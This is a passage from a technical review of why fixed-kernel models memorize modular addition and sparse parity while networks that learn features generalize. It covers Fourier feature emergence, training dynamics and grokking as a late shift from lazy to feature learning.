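|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The columns are nearly equal, so in squared error a symmetric fixed kernel does barely better than storing the answers. The same fractions apply to the classification form, with pairs instead of triples. When each example has m symbols, the kernel machine still needs a constant fraction of all p^m examples.

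### Why the training data are no obstacle

The memorization comes from this network's kernel. Suppose the initial weights in both layers follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Averaged over the random draws and divided by a common factor, the NTK of two triples is 0 if their candidate answers c differ, 1 if they share only c, 2.5 if they share c and one input, and 5 if they are identical. The 5 consists of 1 for sharing c, 1.5 for each of the two shared inputs, and 1 more for being identical.

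This last 1 lets the machine fit any training labels, because it can adjust the output on one triple without affecting the others. On a triple outside the training set the term is absent. What remains is

f(a, b, c) = g_c(a) + h_c(b),

where g_c(a) adds up the coefficients of the training triples that contain a and c, and h_c(b) does the same for b and c, with the part that depends on c alone included in either. Nothing in this formula depends on a and b jointly.

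Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a network of finite width can fit its training data in the lazy regime. It needs a width of n/p, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With 9,409 training triples and p = 97, a network with fewer than 33 neurons cannot fit some sets of labels. The failure to generalize therefore has a different cause than in the lazy image classifiers of Chizat and colleagues or the frozen transformer of Zhong and Andreas, neither of which fit their training data.

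### What networks with small weights can do

Mohamadi and colleagues proved upper bounds on the data that networks need to generalize when their features can change. The bounds apply to networks that fit the training set while keeping their largest weight close to the smallest possible value. For classification, the network must similarly score the correct answer above the others by a large margin relative to its largest weight. Restricting the weights limits how well such networks could fit random labels, so a perfect fit to the training set is unlikely to be an accident.

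| Form, with p = 97 | All examples | Symmetric fixed kernel | Network with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 912,673 triples | a constant fraction | about p² = 9,409 |
| Classification | 9,409 pairs | a constant fraction | about p^(5/3) ≈ 2,050 |

The figures in the last column ignore constants and logarithms, which are large here. The regression bound contains the cube of log n. If its unstated constant were 1, then at p = 97 it would allow an error 27 times that of always predicting zero, even after training on every triple, and it would rule nothing out until p was near 30,000. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows with p but guarantees nothing at p = 97. The experiments, with p between 113 and 613, are better evidence at ordinary sizes, and they support growth as p^(5/3) in the classification form. A training set of 2p^(5/3) pairs is 41% of the table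 for p = 113 and 24% for p = 613.

The upper bounds are useful only if some network with small weights computes modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues constructed one by hand from the Fourier algorithm, with eight neurons for each frequency and no weight larger than 1. They did not prove that gradient descent finds such a network, but in their experiments with a slight penalty on the largest weight, it found networks that generalized and whose largest weight did not grow with p.

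The two classification results also use different measures of error, the share of wrong answers for the upper bound and squared error for the lower bound. A kernel machine could have a large squared error and still answer correctly. If it gave each correct answer 1% of its target value and every other answer 0, its squared error would be 98% of the all-zero predictor's, but the correct answer would always have the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues left a lower bound on accuracy as an open problem and conjectured that equivariance may provide one.

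### Sums of what occurred in training

The formula g_c(a) + h_c(b) is a special case of a more general restriction. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied inputs made of separate components, such as a colour and a shape. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. One-hot inputs have this property, and the kernel of an infinitely wide random network preserves it.

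With two components, the similarity has only three possible values, for inputs that share none, one or both. Suppose the pair (a, b) didn't occur in training. Each training pair then shares a with it, shares b with it, or shares nothing. The weighted sum over the training pairs therefore splits into a part that depends on a, a part that depends on b and a constant, so that

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b).

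For a pair in the training set, the prediction has a third term, f₁₂(a, b), which can take any value, so the model can fit these pairs perfectly. When inputs have more components, the prediction is a sum of values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

The theorem distinguishes tasks by whether their rule has this form. Symbolic addition, in which each symbol has a hidden value and the answer is the ordinary sum of the two values, has this form directly. Inferring A > C from A > B and B > C has it too, since a model can give every item a value and subtract one item's value from the other's. In another task, called context dependence, each input consists of a context and two features, and the context determines which feature decides the answer. A kernel machine can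 use one value for each combination of the context with the first feature and one for each combination with the second, and set the value to zero when the context makes that feature irrelevant. This works for new pairs of features as long as each feature has occurred in both contexts.

Transitive equivalence fails. The task is to infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. Suppose A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all missing from the training set. An additive function must satisfy

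f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides contain the same four values. The right answers are "same" for both pairs on the left and "different" for both on the right, so no threshold can separate them. More training on other pairs would not remove the contradiction.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. The smallest-weight solution that a kernel machine learns usually puts some of the answer into the term f₁₂, which is useless for new pairs. In one symbolic addition example, with values from −4 to 4, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a kernel machine on all pairs that contain a 0. Its predictions for the other pairs were two thirds of the true sum, so 3 + 2 gave 3.33. If the training set had instead included every pair containing at least one of three values, the predictions would have been 6/7 of the true sum. Very deep random networks do worse, because the similarity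 they assign to two inputs depends almost entirely on whether the inputs match in every component, so they again act like a lookup table.

Context dependence has a different weakness. In the hardest version, the training set leaves out every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Predicting the category from the context alone is right for two thirds of the remaining data but always wrong on the cases left out. The kernel machines got either all or none of these test cases right, depending on the random network that supplied the features.

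Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar distortions in image networks trained in the usual way. The networks' sums were also too small, and they did worse than chance on the hardest context task. All the tasks had additive solutions, so the experiments don't test whether a network that changes its features can go beyond the additive form.

### An averaging argument for modular addition

Symbolic addition passes the test, and modular addition differs from it only in wrapping around at p. But a network for modular addition has a separate score for each possible answer, which gives it more freedom than a single sum. The short argument below, which is in neither paper, shows that additive scores still cannot give the right answer for every pair of inputs.

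Suppose the score of answer c for the pair (a, b) is g_c(a) + h_c(b). If a is fixed and b runs through all p values, the correct answer a + b is each of the p answers exactly once. The average of g_c(a) over the correct answers therefore equals its average over all answers. The same holds for h when b is fixed instead. Over the full table, the correct answer's mean score thus equals the mean score of all answers. If the correct answer scored strictly highest for every pair, its mean would be higher, so at least one pair gets a wrong or tied answer.

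The argument rules out perfect accuracy but not high accuracy. For example, the scores −c² + 2ca + 2cb are additive and differ from −(c − a − b)² only by a term that doesn't depend on c, so they are highest at c = a + b whenever a + b is less than p. For p = 97, they give the right answer for 50.5% of the pairs and fail on every pair whose sum wraps around. Additivity alone therefore doesn't force accuracy down to chance. A symmetric kernel machine may still do much worse than this example, because these scores use the order of the numbers, which one-hot inputs don't supply.

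The argument also needs the scores to be additive on every pair, but a kernel machine's scores have an extra term on the training pairs. If the training set is missing only a few pairs, additive scores may be right on all the missing ones.

### Parity

For p = 2, modular addition tests whether two bits differ, which is the smallest case of a parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a sparse parity on a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the entries at a small number k of fixed positions, and the learner doesn't know which positions these are. With d = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 possible sets of positions, so specifying the rule takes just over 17 bits.

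The counting argument also applies here, because any two different parities are uncorrelated on uniformly random inputs, so every possible set of positions adds a perpendicular direction. A kernel machine with n training examples can combine only n functions, so on average over the possible sets it can remove at most a fraction n/161,700 of the squared error. Removing half the error takes at least 80,850 examples, or about 38 million when k = 5. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) shows more generally that kernel methods need a number of dimensions that grows as d to a power proportional to k.

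Feature learning reduces the required model size on this task more than it reduces the required data. In the same paper, the guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent requires on the order of d^k examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about d^(k−1) for a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The network trained this way needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with k but doesn't depend on d, so it doesn't have to contain a feature for every possible set of positions.

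The separation is sharper when the inputs aren't uniform. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) described input distributions under which a two-layer network learns sparse parities by gradient descent but no linear method on fixed features learns them efficiently. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) restates the result using the hinge loss, max(1 − ŷy, 0), where y is the label and ŷ the prediction. A network of polynomial size reaches a small loss in polynomially many steps. Any kernel method whose dimension and weights are polynomial in d has a loss of at least 1/3, compared with 1 for a predictor that always outputs 0.

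*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the gap between feature-learning networks and fixed-feature models to the structure of the inputs. In the distributions it studies, each relevant position correlates with the label on its own, so the first gradients point towards those positions. A fixed-feature model can't use the same correlations to build new features.

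Learning features doesn't guarantee success either. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that gradient descent with small random perturbations cannot train a two-layer network to compute any fixed parity above a certain size. Gaussian elimination can find noiseless parities in polynomial time, so the obstacle in these cases is the training method, and a lazy network would have no advantage.

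### What the theorems assume

The bound on modular addition applies only to kernels that treat the symbols alike. Suppose a kernel compares two triples (a, b, c) and equals 1 if a + b − c has the same remainder modulo p for both, and 0 otherwise. After training on a single correct triple, it gives the right output on all p³ triples. This kernel is fixed, but its designer built the addition rule into it. A less extreme encoding, such as representing the numbers as points on a circle, would also break that symmetry between symbols and might give a fixed kernel useful information about the order of the numbers.

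Random irregularities in the kernel are less useful. A finite network's kernel isn't perfectly symmetric for any particular draw of the weights, and Mohamadi and colleagues average over draws to account for this. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested 100 random representations for each setting, and some of these representations produced clearly non-additive predictions. On transitive equivalence, all of them fitted the training set, but their test accuracy was at chance on average because the deviations from additivity were unrelated to the task.

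The theorem also requires choosing the kernel before the training answers are known. Without this condition the theorem would be false, since any trained predictor Ψ is a kernel machine with the kernel Ψ(x)Ψ(x′). The kernel in Domingos's result depends on training in a similar way, and so does the NTK of a network after its features have changed. Kernels that adapt to the data can succeed on relational tasks where fixed ones fail.

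Finally, the bound weakens as the training set grows. Power and colleagues trained networks that generalized from half of a table, and the theorem still separates these networks from symmetric kernel machines. But a network that generalizes only after seeing nearly the whole table would provide little evidence of feature learning.

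## How changing features assemble an algorithm

When training starts from small random weights, gradient descent can turn each hidden neuron from a mixture of all frequencies into a wave with a single frequency. Together, the neurons then carry out the Fourier algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for this process in a two-layer network. Its proofs cover early training under simplifying assumptions, and the evidence for the rest comes from experiments.

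### The gradient on one neuron

A hidden neuron in this network has an input weight w(a) for each symbol a, which it uses for both inputs, and an output weight v(c) for each answer c. In the theory the neuron squares its input, so it adds v(c)(w(a) + w(b))² to the score of answer c. Any list of p weights is a constant plus a sum of waves. The constants hardly change during early training, and without them

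w(a) = Σ_k A_k cos(2πka/p + s_k) and v(c) = Σ_k B_k cos(2πkc/p + u_k).

A_k and B_k are the magnitudes of the waves, and the phases s_k and u_k are their shifts. Random weights contain a little of each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

While the weights are small, all the scores are close to zero and the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Lowering the cross-entropy loss then amounts to raising the right answer's score above the average score. Of the terms in (w(a) + w(b))², only 2w(a)w(b) helps with this. The terms w(a)² and w(b)² each depend on a single input, so by the averaging argument given earlier for additive scores they favour no answer overall. Over the whole table, the neuron gives the right answer an average lead of

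½ Σ_k A_k² B_k cos D_k, where D_k = 2s_k − u_k.

D_k is the misalignment between the two layers, and it is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. The factor of two arises because the product w(a)w(b) multiplies two waves with phase s, which produces a wave in a + b with phase 2s.

Following the gradient of this lead gives the equations of He and colleagues:

dA_k/dt = 2p A_k B_k cos D_k

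dB_k/dt = p A_k² cos D_k

dD_k/dt = −p (4B_k + A_k²/B_k) sin D_k

The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus. Each frequency in each neuron evolves independently of the others, but the two layers depend on each other because each layer's weights grow only at frequencies that the other layer's weights already contain.

The third equation moves D_k towards zero from any starting value except exactly 180°. If D_k starts above 90°, the magnitudes shrink until D_k falls below 90°, and then grow. Alignment happens early. If both magnitudes start at σ and D_k starts at 90°, D_k has fallen to 4° by the time B_k has doubled.

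### Competition between frequencies

Suppose all the frequencies in a neuron start with both magnitudes equal to σ and differ only in misalignment. The table below gives B_k divided by its starting value, calculated from the three equations. Time is in units of 1/(pσ), so smaller starting weights slow the whole process.

| Initial misalignment | Time 0.5 | Time 0.6 | Time 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
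| 0° | 4.1 | 22 | 155 |
| 45° | 3.4 | 9.8 | 16 |
| 90° | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 135° | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The best-aligned frequency is only 1.2 times as large as the next one at time 0.5, but nearly ten times as large at time 0.62. This growth is faster than exponential because a squaring neuron's output is a product of three weights. The second-order terms in the expansion by Ziyin and colleagues vanish for such a neuron because the slope of x² at zero is zero. The equations are accurate only while the scores are close to zero, so the table shows how one frequency outgrows the others but not its final size.

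He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. They proved that when all magnitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. Their simulations show that a larger starting magnitude also helps. According to the equations, a frequency that starts 45° out of alignment overtakes a perfectly aligned one if its weights start about 5% larger, and one that starts 90° out of alignment needs weights about 21% larger.

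The proofs assume neurons that square their input, training on the complete table, very small starting weights and infinitely small steps. The theorem on phase alignment also ignores the approximation error, which disappears only as σ goes to zero. Another theorem assumes that each neuron starts with only one frequency and shows that the other frequencies stay negligible while the weights remain within a constant factor of their starting size.

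In less restricted experiments, He and colleagues trained 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23, using ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron ended up with one frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, and all 11 frequencies were represented. Squaring neurons often trained unstably, because a few with well-aligned starting phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. The squaring activation used in the theory is easier to analyse but works less well in practice. For ReLU, He and colleagues proved that the gradient also adds components at some multiples of a neuron's main frequency, in inverse proportion to the square of the multiple, so the waves are nearly but not exactly pure.

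A lazy network fits the data before this competition has changed its neurons much. If its weights have moved by only 1% by then, each neuron still contains all its frequencies in nearly their original proportions.

### How neurons cancel each other's errors

A neuron with a single frequency k and aligned phases still makes errors. Writing ω for 2πk/p and s for its input phase, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

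cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2s) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4s)].

The first term in the square brackets is the score from the Fourier algorithm. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, so neurons with the same frequency and different phases can cancel them. Three equally strong neurons with phases 0°, 60° and 120° are enough. Doubling these phases gives 0°, 120° and 240°, and quadrupling them gives the same three angles in another order, so each unwanted term sums to zero across the three neurons.

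The factor in front, which is the square of the one that weakened the Pizza network, doesn't cancel. Summed over all frequencies, it gives two wrong answers, 2a and 2b modulo p, each half the right answer's lead over the rest. For p = 23, a = 5 and b = 20, the right answer is 2, and 10 and 17 each get half its lead. The network still answers correctly, and large enough weights bring its probability for the right answer as close to 1 as desired.

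He et al. tested how much this variety matters by building predictors for p = 23 with 128 neurons of fixed strength. The cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with a single frequency, 0.03 with four and about 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven. When all eleven frequencies were present but the phases were confined to a 72° range, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from uniform guessing.

They also replaced the activation in a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed perfect with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and when the phases are spread evenly, the contributions from x cancel. So the trained network depends on the |x| part, which resembles the square in the theory.

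The variety comes from the random initialization. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, input phases that start evenly spread stay that way. The random initialization also gives each frequency roughly the same number of neurons, although the theorem on the final scores assumes exactly equal numbers and strengths.

Since the theory uses the full table, it explains which features form but not why a network would give the right answers for pairs it has never seen. He et al. also trained a network on 75% of the table with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By the time the network fitted the training pairs, its neurons had begun to specialize, but other frequencies still disturbed the pattern. The network failed on unseen pairs, except those whose reversed version, (b, a) instead of (a, b), was in the training set. Training removed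 the extra frequencies only later.

### Three stages of training

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed networks that train on part of the table and start with hidden weights of ordinary size. He divided their training into three stages according to the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. Let F contain the hidden values, with a row for each training pair and a column for each neuron, let Y contain the right answers in one-hot form, and let V be the output weights. Subtract the average from each column of F and Y. For squared error, gradient descent then pushes the hidden values in the direction

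G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ,

which is the remaining error passed back through the output weights.

In the first stage, V is still random, so G is mostly noise and the hidden features barely change. Meanwhile the output layer fits the training answers by combining the random features. With weight decay of strength η, it stops slightly short of a perfect fit, and G settles at

G = η(FFᵀ + ηI)⁻¹ YYᵀF (FᵀF + ηI)⁻¹,

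where I is the identity matrix.

In the second stage, the neurons learn separately. Random features in a wide layer are nearly uncorrelated, so both inverses are close to multiples of I and G is approximately proportional to ηYYᵀF, in which the gradient for each neuron doesn't depend on the other neurons' values. Before the averages are subtracted, YYᵀ has a 1 wherever two training pairs have the same answer and a 0 elsewhere, so the gradient raises a neuron's value on a pair if the neuron already has high values on other pairs with the same answer. For example, it pushes the neuron to respond similarly to 3 + 4 and 5 + 2.

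Tian showed that each neuron then climbs an energy function,

E = ½ Σ_c (sum of the neuron's centred values over training pairs with answer c)².

He proved that for squaring neurons, weights of fixed length, the full table and an odd modulus p, every local maximum of E is a wave with a single frequency. All these maxima have the same height, p/16, so the starting weights determine the frequency, as in the competition described by He et al. The nonlinearity is essential because, by the same averaging argument, any linear function of the inputs has the same average for every answer.

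A random sample on the order of p log p pairs is enough to preserve these maxima. This grows more slowly than the p^(5/3) pairs in the bound by Mohamadi and colleagues, but the result does not guarantee that training reaches the maxima. When Tian trained networks on 20% of the table with p = 127, they learned Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005, they learned features that had higher energy on the training pairs but did not generalize. Tian also proved that if all the training pairs have the same answer, the best feature memorizes pairs. A network can therefore leave the lazy regime and learn features that only memorize.

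In the third stage, the neurons interact, because their values have become correlated and the inverses in G are no longer close to multiples of I. If two neurons respond similarly, the last factor in G subtracts part of each one's values from the other's gradient, which makes them less similar. If the hidden layer has learned only some of the frequencies, the energy changes so that its only maxima are at the frequencies the layer hasn't learned. In the equations of He and colleagues, by contrast, a neuron's training doesn't depend on what the others have learned, and only the random initialization ensures that the network covers the frequencies.

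*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) repeated Tian's experiment with p = 71, 2,048 neurons and 40% of the table. Among the 200 most similar pairs of neurons, the predicted sign of the interaction was right for 86.5% after 50 passes through the training data (epochs) and for 98.5% after 300. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule follows from the algebra of matrix inverses for any set of features, so the mismatches must come from approximation or rounding in the calculation. The median similarity of these pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.64, which does show the correlations that the third stage requires. With squaring neurons, the updates to the hidden weights also concentrated in two directions in all 15 runs. But this happened about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, and it didn't happen with ReLU, so it can't be what makes networks generalize.

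The evidence that training depends on G is more direct. Without weight decay, the output layer can fit the training data perfectly, which makes G vanish. In Tian's experiments with the same settings, networks generalized with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. He considers weight decay sufficient but not necessary, since G also contains useful information before the fit is complete. Setting the output weights to zero at the start removes the initial noise from G, and in deeper networks with little data this cut training time by up to a factor of ten. The theory doesn't predict how long the transitions between stages take, and its description of the maxima applies only to tasks with the structure of a mathematical group, such as modular addition.

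### Why the final features are waves

Fourier features also give the right answer the largest lead for a given size of weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) used this to explain the final features before the newer work followed them through training. The margin is the smallest lead of the right answer over any other answer, across all pairs of inputs. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin without changing any answers, so margins are compared at a fixed weight size. When a weak weight penalty is added to the cross-entropy loss, the best solution is close to the one with the largest margin at a fixed weight size.

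The formula for a neuron's average lead, ½ Σ_k A_k² B_k cos D_k, shows why a large margin favours single frequencies. If the totals of A_k² and B_k² are fixed, the sum is largest when one frequency has all the weight and its D_k is zero. A neuron that divides its weights equally between two frequencies gets 71% of that lead, and one with 11 equally weighted frequencies gets 30%. He and colleagues point out that minimizing the loss while the weights are small is approximately the same as maximizing the average lead, so the first steps of training already favour the features of the final solution.

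The network's margin depends on both the average lead of each neuron and how well the neurons cancel each other's errors. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* proves that sufficiently wide networks can reach the largest possible margin for sums of any number of inputs, and that when they do, each hidden neuron aligns with a specific Fourier spectrum.

For two inputs, this result measures the size of the weights by adding the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds the squares. A squaring neuron's output grows as the cube of that length, so a penalty on squares favours a few large neurons over many small ones. The margin results also describe the best solution but don't prove that gradient descent finds it.

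In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compare solutions by how many nearby weight settings fit almost as well. If the volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ, a smaller λ means more of them fit. The researchers derive formulas for λ in squaring networks and argue that the generalizing solution has a smaller λ than the memorizing one. The comparison ranks the two solutions, but the researchers rely on measurements during training to determine when a network moves from one to the other.

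### Sparse parity

When networks learn sparse parity, small differences in the first gradients also determine which features grow. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* used this to explain why networks seem to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeed.

Take a ReLU neuron whose input weights all start at 1, so that it is active when the sum of the d entries is positive. The label is the product of the k relevant entries. The gradient on input weight j is proportional to the average of the label times entry j over all inputs, counting only those on which the neuron is active. If entry j is relevant, it cancels from the label, because its square is 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 entries. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 entries. Products of more entries are more weakly correlated with the sign of the sum. With d = 101 and k = 4, the average has a size of about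 0.0004 for a relevant entry and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one. The first step therefore moves the relevant weights about 32 times as far. (For k = 3 the neuron also needs a constant offset, because otherwise these averages are zero by symmetry.)

The loss barely changes at this point. A parity is uncorrelated with any function that ignores even one of its k entries, so the network can't reduce its error until its neurons respond to all k together. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Merrill and colleagues (2023) that the weights of specific neurons grow before a network generalizes on sparse parity.

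An average of 0.0004 is also hard to detect, because it takes about three million examples for the signal to exceed the random variation in the average. For fixed k, the number of examples needed grows as d^(k−1), the same rate as in the guarantee by Kou and colleagues. The signal gets weaker as k increases, which is consistent with Shoshani and Shamir's proof that training fails on large parities, where the gradient contains too little information about how the features should change.

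## Grokking as a late move from lazy to feature learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed that the early fit in a grokking run is a kernel solution, reached with the network's initial features, and that generalization begins when training changes those features. If they are right, researchers can use a grokking run on modular addition for an unusually well-controlled comparison of lazy and feature learning, because the network, data and training method stay the same throughout. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved a version of the proposal for networks with large initial weights and slight weight decay in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*.

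### A network that starts with the wrong features

Kumar and colleagues looked for the simplest network that groks and settled on one that learns a quadratic function. Its output is

f(x) = (α/N) Σ_i φ(w_i · x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2,

where N is the number of neurons, w_i holds the input weights of neuron i and α is the output scale. All the output weights stay at 1, so training changes only the w_i. The number ε sets how strongly each neuron curves. Each input x is a list of D random numbers with variance 1/D, and the target is

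y(x) = ½(β · x)²,

which depends on the input only through its component along one direction, β.

The network's output depends on the weights only through two averages over the neurons. One is the mean weight vector w̄, and the other is M, the mean of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, which records the directions in which the neurons point. In these terms,

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

So the network is a linear function plus a quadratic one, while the target has no linear part at all.

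Before training, the neurons of a wide network point equally in all directions, so w̄ is zero and M is the identity matrix. The initial NTK is then x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)². Its eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for the kind of quadratic function the network has to learn. (The paper's main text prints ε in place of ε² here, but its derivation gives the square.) A lazy network learns each kind of function at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so it learns the linear functions D/(2ε²) times as fast as the quadratic ones. With D = 100, this ratio is 50 for ε = 1 and 5,000 for ε = 0.1.

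This preference does harm when there are few training examples. Any small random sample contains chance correlations between the target and linear functions, so the network can lower its training loss with a linear function that is useless elsewhere. The formula for the test loss makes this visible. It has three parts:

¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D.

The part with Tr M, the sum of M's diagonal entries, compares the overall strength of the network's quadratic function with that of the target. The part with ββᵀ measures misalignment, or how far the neurons are from pointing along β. The part with w̄ penalizes any linear function. All three vanish only if both every neuron points along β or directly against it and the two groups cancel in w̄.

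In the grokking run, the linear part (the one with w̄) grew while the training loss was falling, which raised the test loss. The misalignment began to fall only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. The test loss therefore directly reflects a change of features, because M can approach a multiple of ββᵀ only if the neurons turn. Kumar and colleagues saw the same sequence when they also trained the output weights, and grokking persisted for targets with several relevant directions or of higher degree.

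### Three conditions for a delay

According to Kumar and colleagues, this kind of grokking requires poor kernel-task alignment, an intermediate amount of data and a lazy start.

Alignment matters because a network whose initial features suit the target generalizes as it fits. Poor alignment makes the kernel solution poor and also helps push the network out of the lazy regime. If a lazy network fits the labels y exactly, the squared distance its weights travel is about yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of initial similarities between the training examples. In the earlier example of two inputs with similarity 0.9, this is 1.05 for the labels (1, 1) and 20 for the labels (1, −1), so the weights travel 4.4 times as far to fit the second pair. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the weights travel further.

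The amount of data matters because, on this task, a fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that changes its features needs only on the order of D. Between these amounts, the kernel solution fails, but feature learning can find a better one. In three runs that differed only in the number of examples, the network failed with 50, grokked with 120 and generalized from the outset with 500. With 50 examples, it kept its linear function and did worse than random.

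The lazy start delays generalization. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α², as Chizat and colleagues did, so that the output moves at the same speed for every α. The output moves α times as fast as the weights, up to a fixed factor, so at α = 10 the weights move a tenth as fast as at α = 1, while the training loss initially falls on nearly the same schedule. The features therefore take longer to change, and generalization, which depends on them, comes later.

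Grokking also requires the weights to keep changing after the early fit. With squared error and no weight decay, the gradient vanishes once the fit is exact, but a network can answer every training example correctly while there is still some loss left to reduce. In one of the runs by Kumar and colleagues on modular addition, training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was still about 0.06. The training loss continued to fall, and between 3,000 and 4,000 epochs the test loss dropped below 0.06 and the network began to answer the test pairs correctly.

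### Tests of the conditions

On the quadratic task, the delay grew continuously with α. It disappeared at small α, and at very large α the network had a poor final test loss because it behaved almost like kernel regression. Lowering ε, which worsens the alignment, also lengthened the delay, but these networks reached a lower final test loss. Kumar and colleagues explain that bad initial features force the network to learn good ones, whereas slightly better initial features let it fit the data without learning good ones.

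They then varied the alignment by changing the labels while keeping the network and inputs fixed. An eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix assigns a number to every training input, so it can serve as a set of labels, and eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues are better aligned with the kernel. The network generalized immediately on labels from the top eigenvector, grokked on labels from the 70th, and never generalized on labels from the 100th with that amount of data. This is good evidence that alignment affects the delay. In another run on the quadratic task, they mixed a small amount of the final solution into the initial weights, and the early rise in test loss disappeared.

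The remaining tests use networks that other researchers had already seen grok. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept the large initial weights and reduced α. The delay shrank continuously and was gone at α = 0.0001. This fits the earlier result that laziness in a two-layer network depends on σ²α, and it suggests that large initial weights cause delays by making the network lazy.

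They repeated the test on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used to study modular addition. The delay was barely visible with α = 0.15, but long with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. These results are harder to interpret than those on the quadratic task, because the transformer uses cross-entropy loss, and multiplying its scores by α also changes how confident its predictions are.

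Earlier explanations by Liu and colleagues and by Varma and colleagues attribute grokking to a fall in the size of the weights. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23 with squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weights grew, as did their network for the quadratic task, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. The modular addition run is less informative about feature learning, because the training set contained 90% of the addition table. With that much data and a modulus of 23, the lower bound on the error of a symmetric fixed kernel is negative, so it doesn't rule out such a kernel learning the task.

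### Measuring the kernel during grokking

If the early fit is lazy, the NTK should stay nearly constant until the network has fitted its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on modular addition by comparing an approximation of the kernel during training with its initial value. In the two-layer network with squaring neurons, the kernel changed very little before the fit and by orders of magnitude more afterwards. This held in both the regression form of the task, for which they used 20,000 random examples, and the classification form.

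Together with their lower bound for fixed kernels, this result gives a fairly complete account of the two-layer case. The kernel barely changes while the network memorizes the training data, and the network generalizes after the kernel has changed. However, the plots show the absolute size of the change. If the weights grew after the network fit the training data, this number would rise even if the relative similarities between inputs stayed the same. The small change before the fit is more informative, though it would also be easier to judge as a share of the initial kernel.

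The evidence for transformers is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernel of a one-layer transformer also stayed nearly constant until the network had fitted the training pairs. They trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and caution that nobody has shown that AdamW initially follows a kernel method as gradient descent does. Kumar and colleagues compared a similar transformer with its linearized model and found that the transformer's loss soon departed from the linearized model's, even though the transformer still grokked. They attribute this to weight decay.

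These two findings are compatible. A nearly constant kernel describes how the outputs respond to small weight changes. But AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight separately and shrinks the weights, so the outputs needn't follow the kernel's predictions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy to feature learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. No one has proven that the early fit is a kernel solution in the transformers where Power and colleagues first saw grokking.

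### How weight decay ends the lazy phase

Lyu and colleagues proved how long the lazy phase lasts when weight decay ends it. They consider networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms has this property, although the proof also assumes smooth neurons. The initial weights are σ times a fixed list of numbers, the initial output is zero, and the weight decay strength λ shrinks as a power of σ as σ grows.

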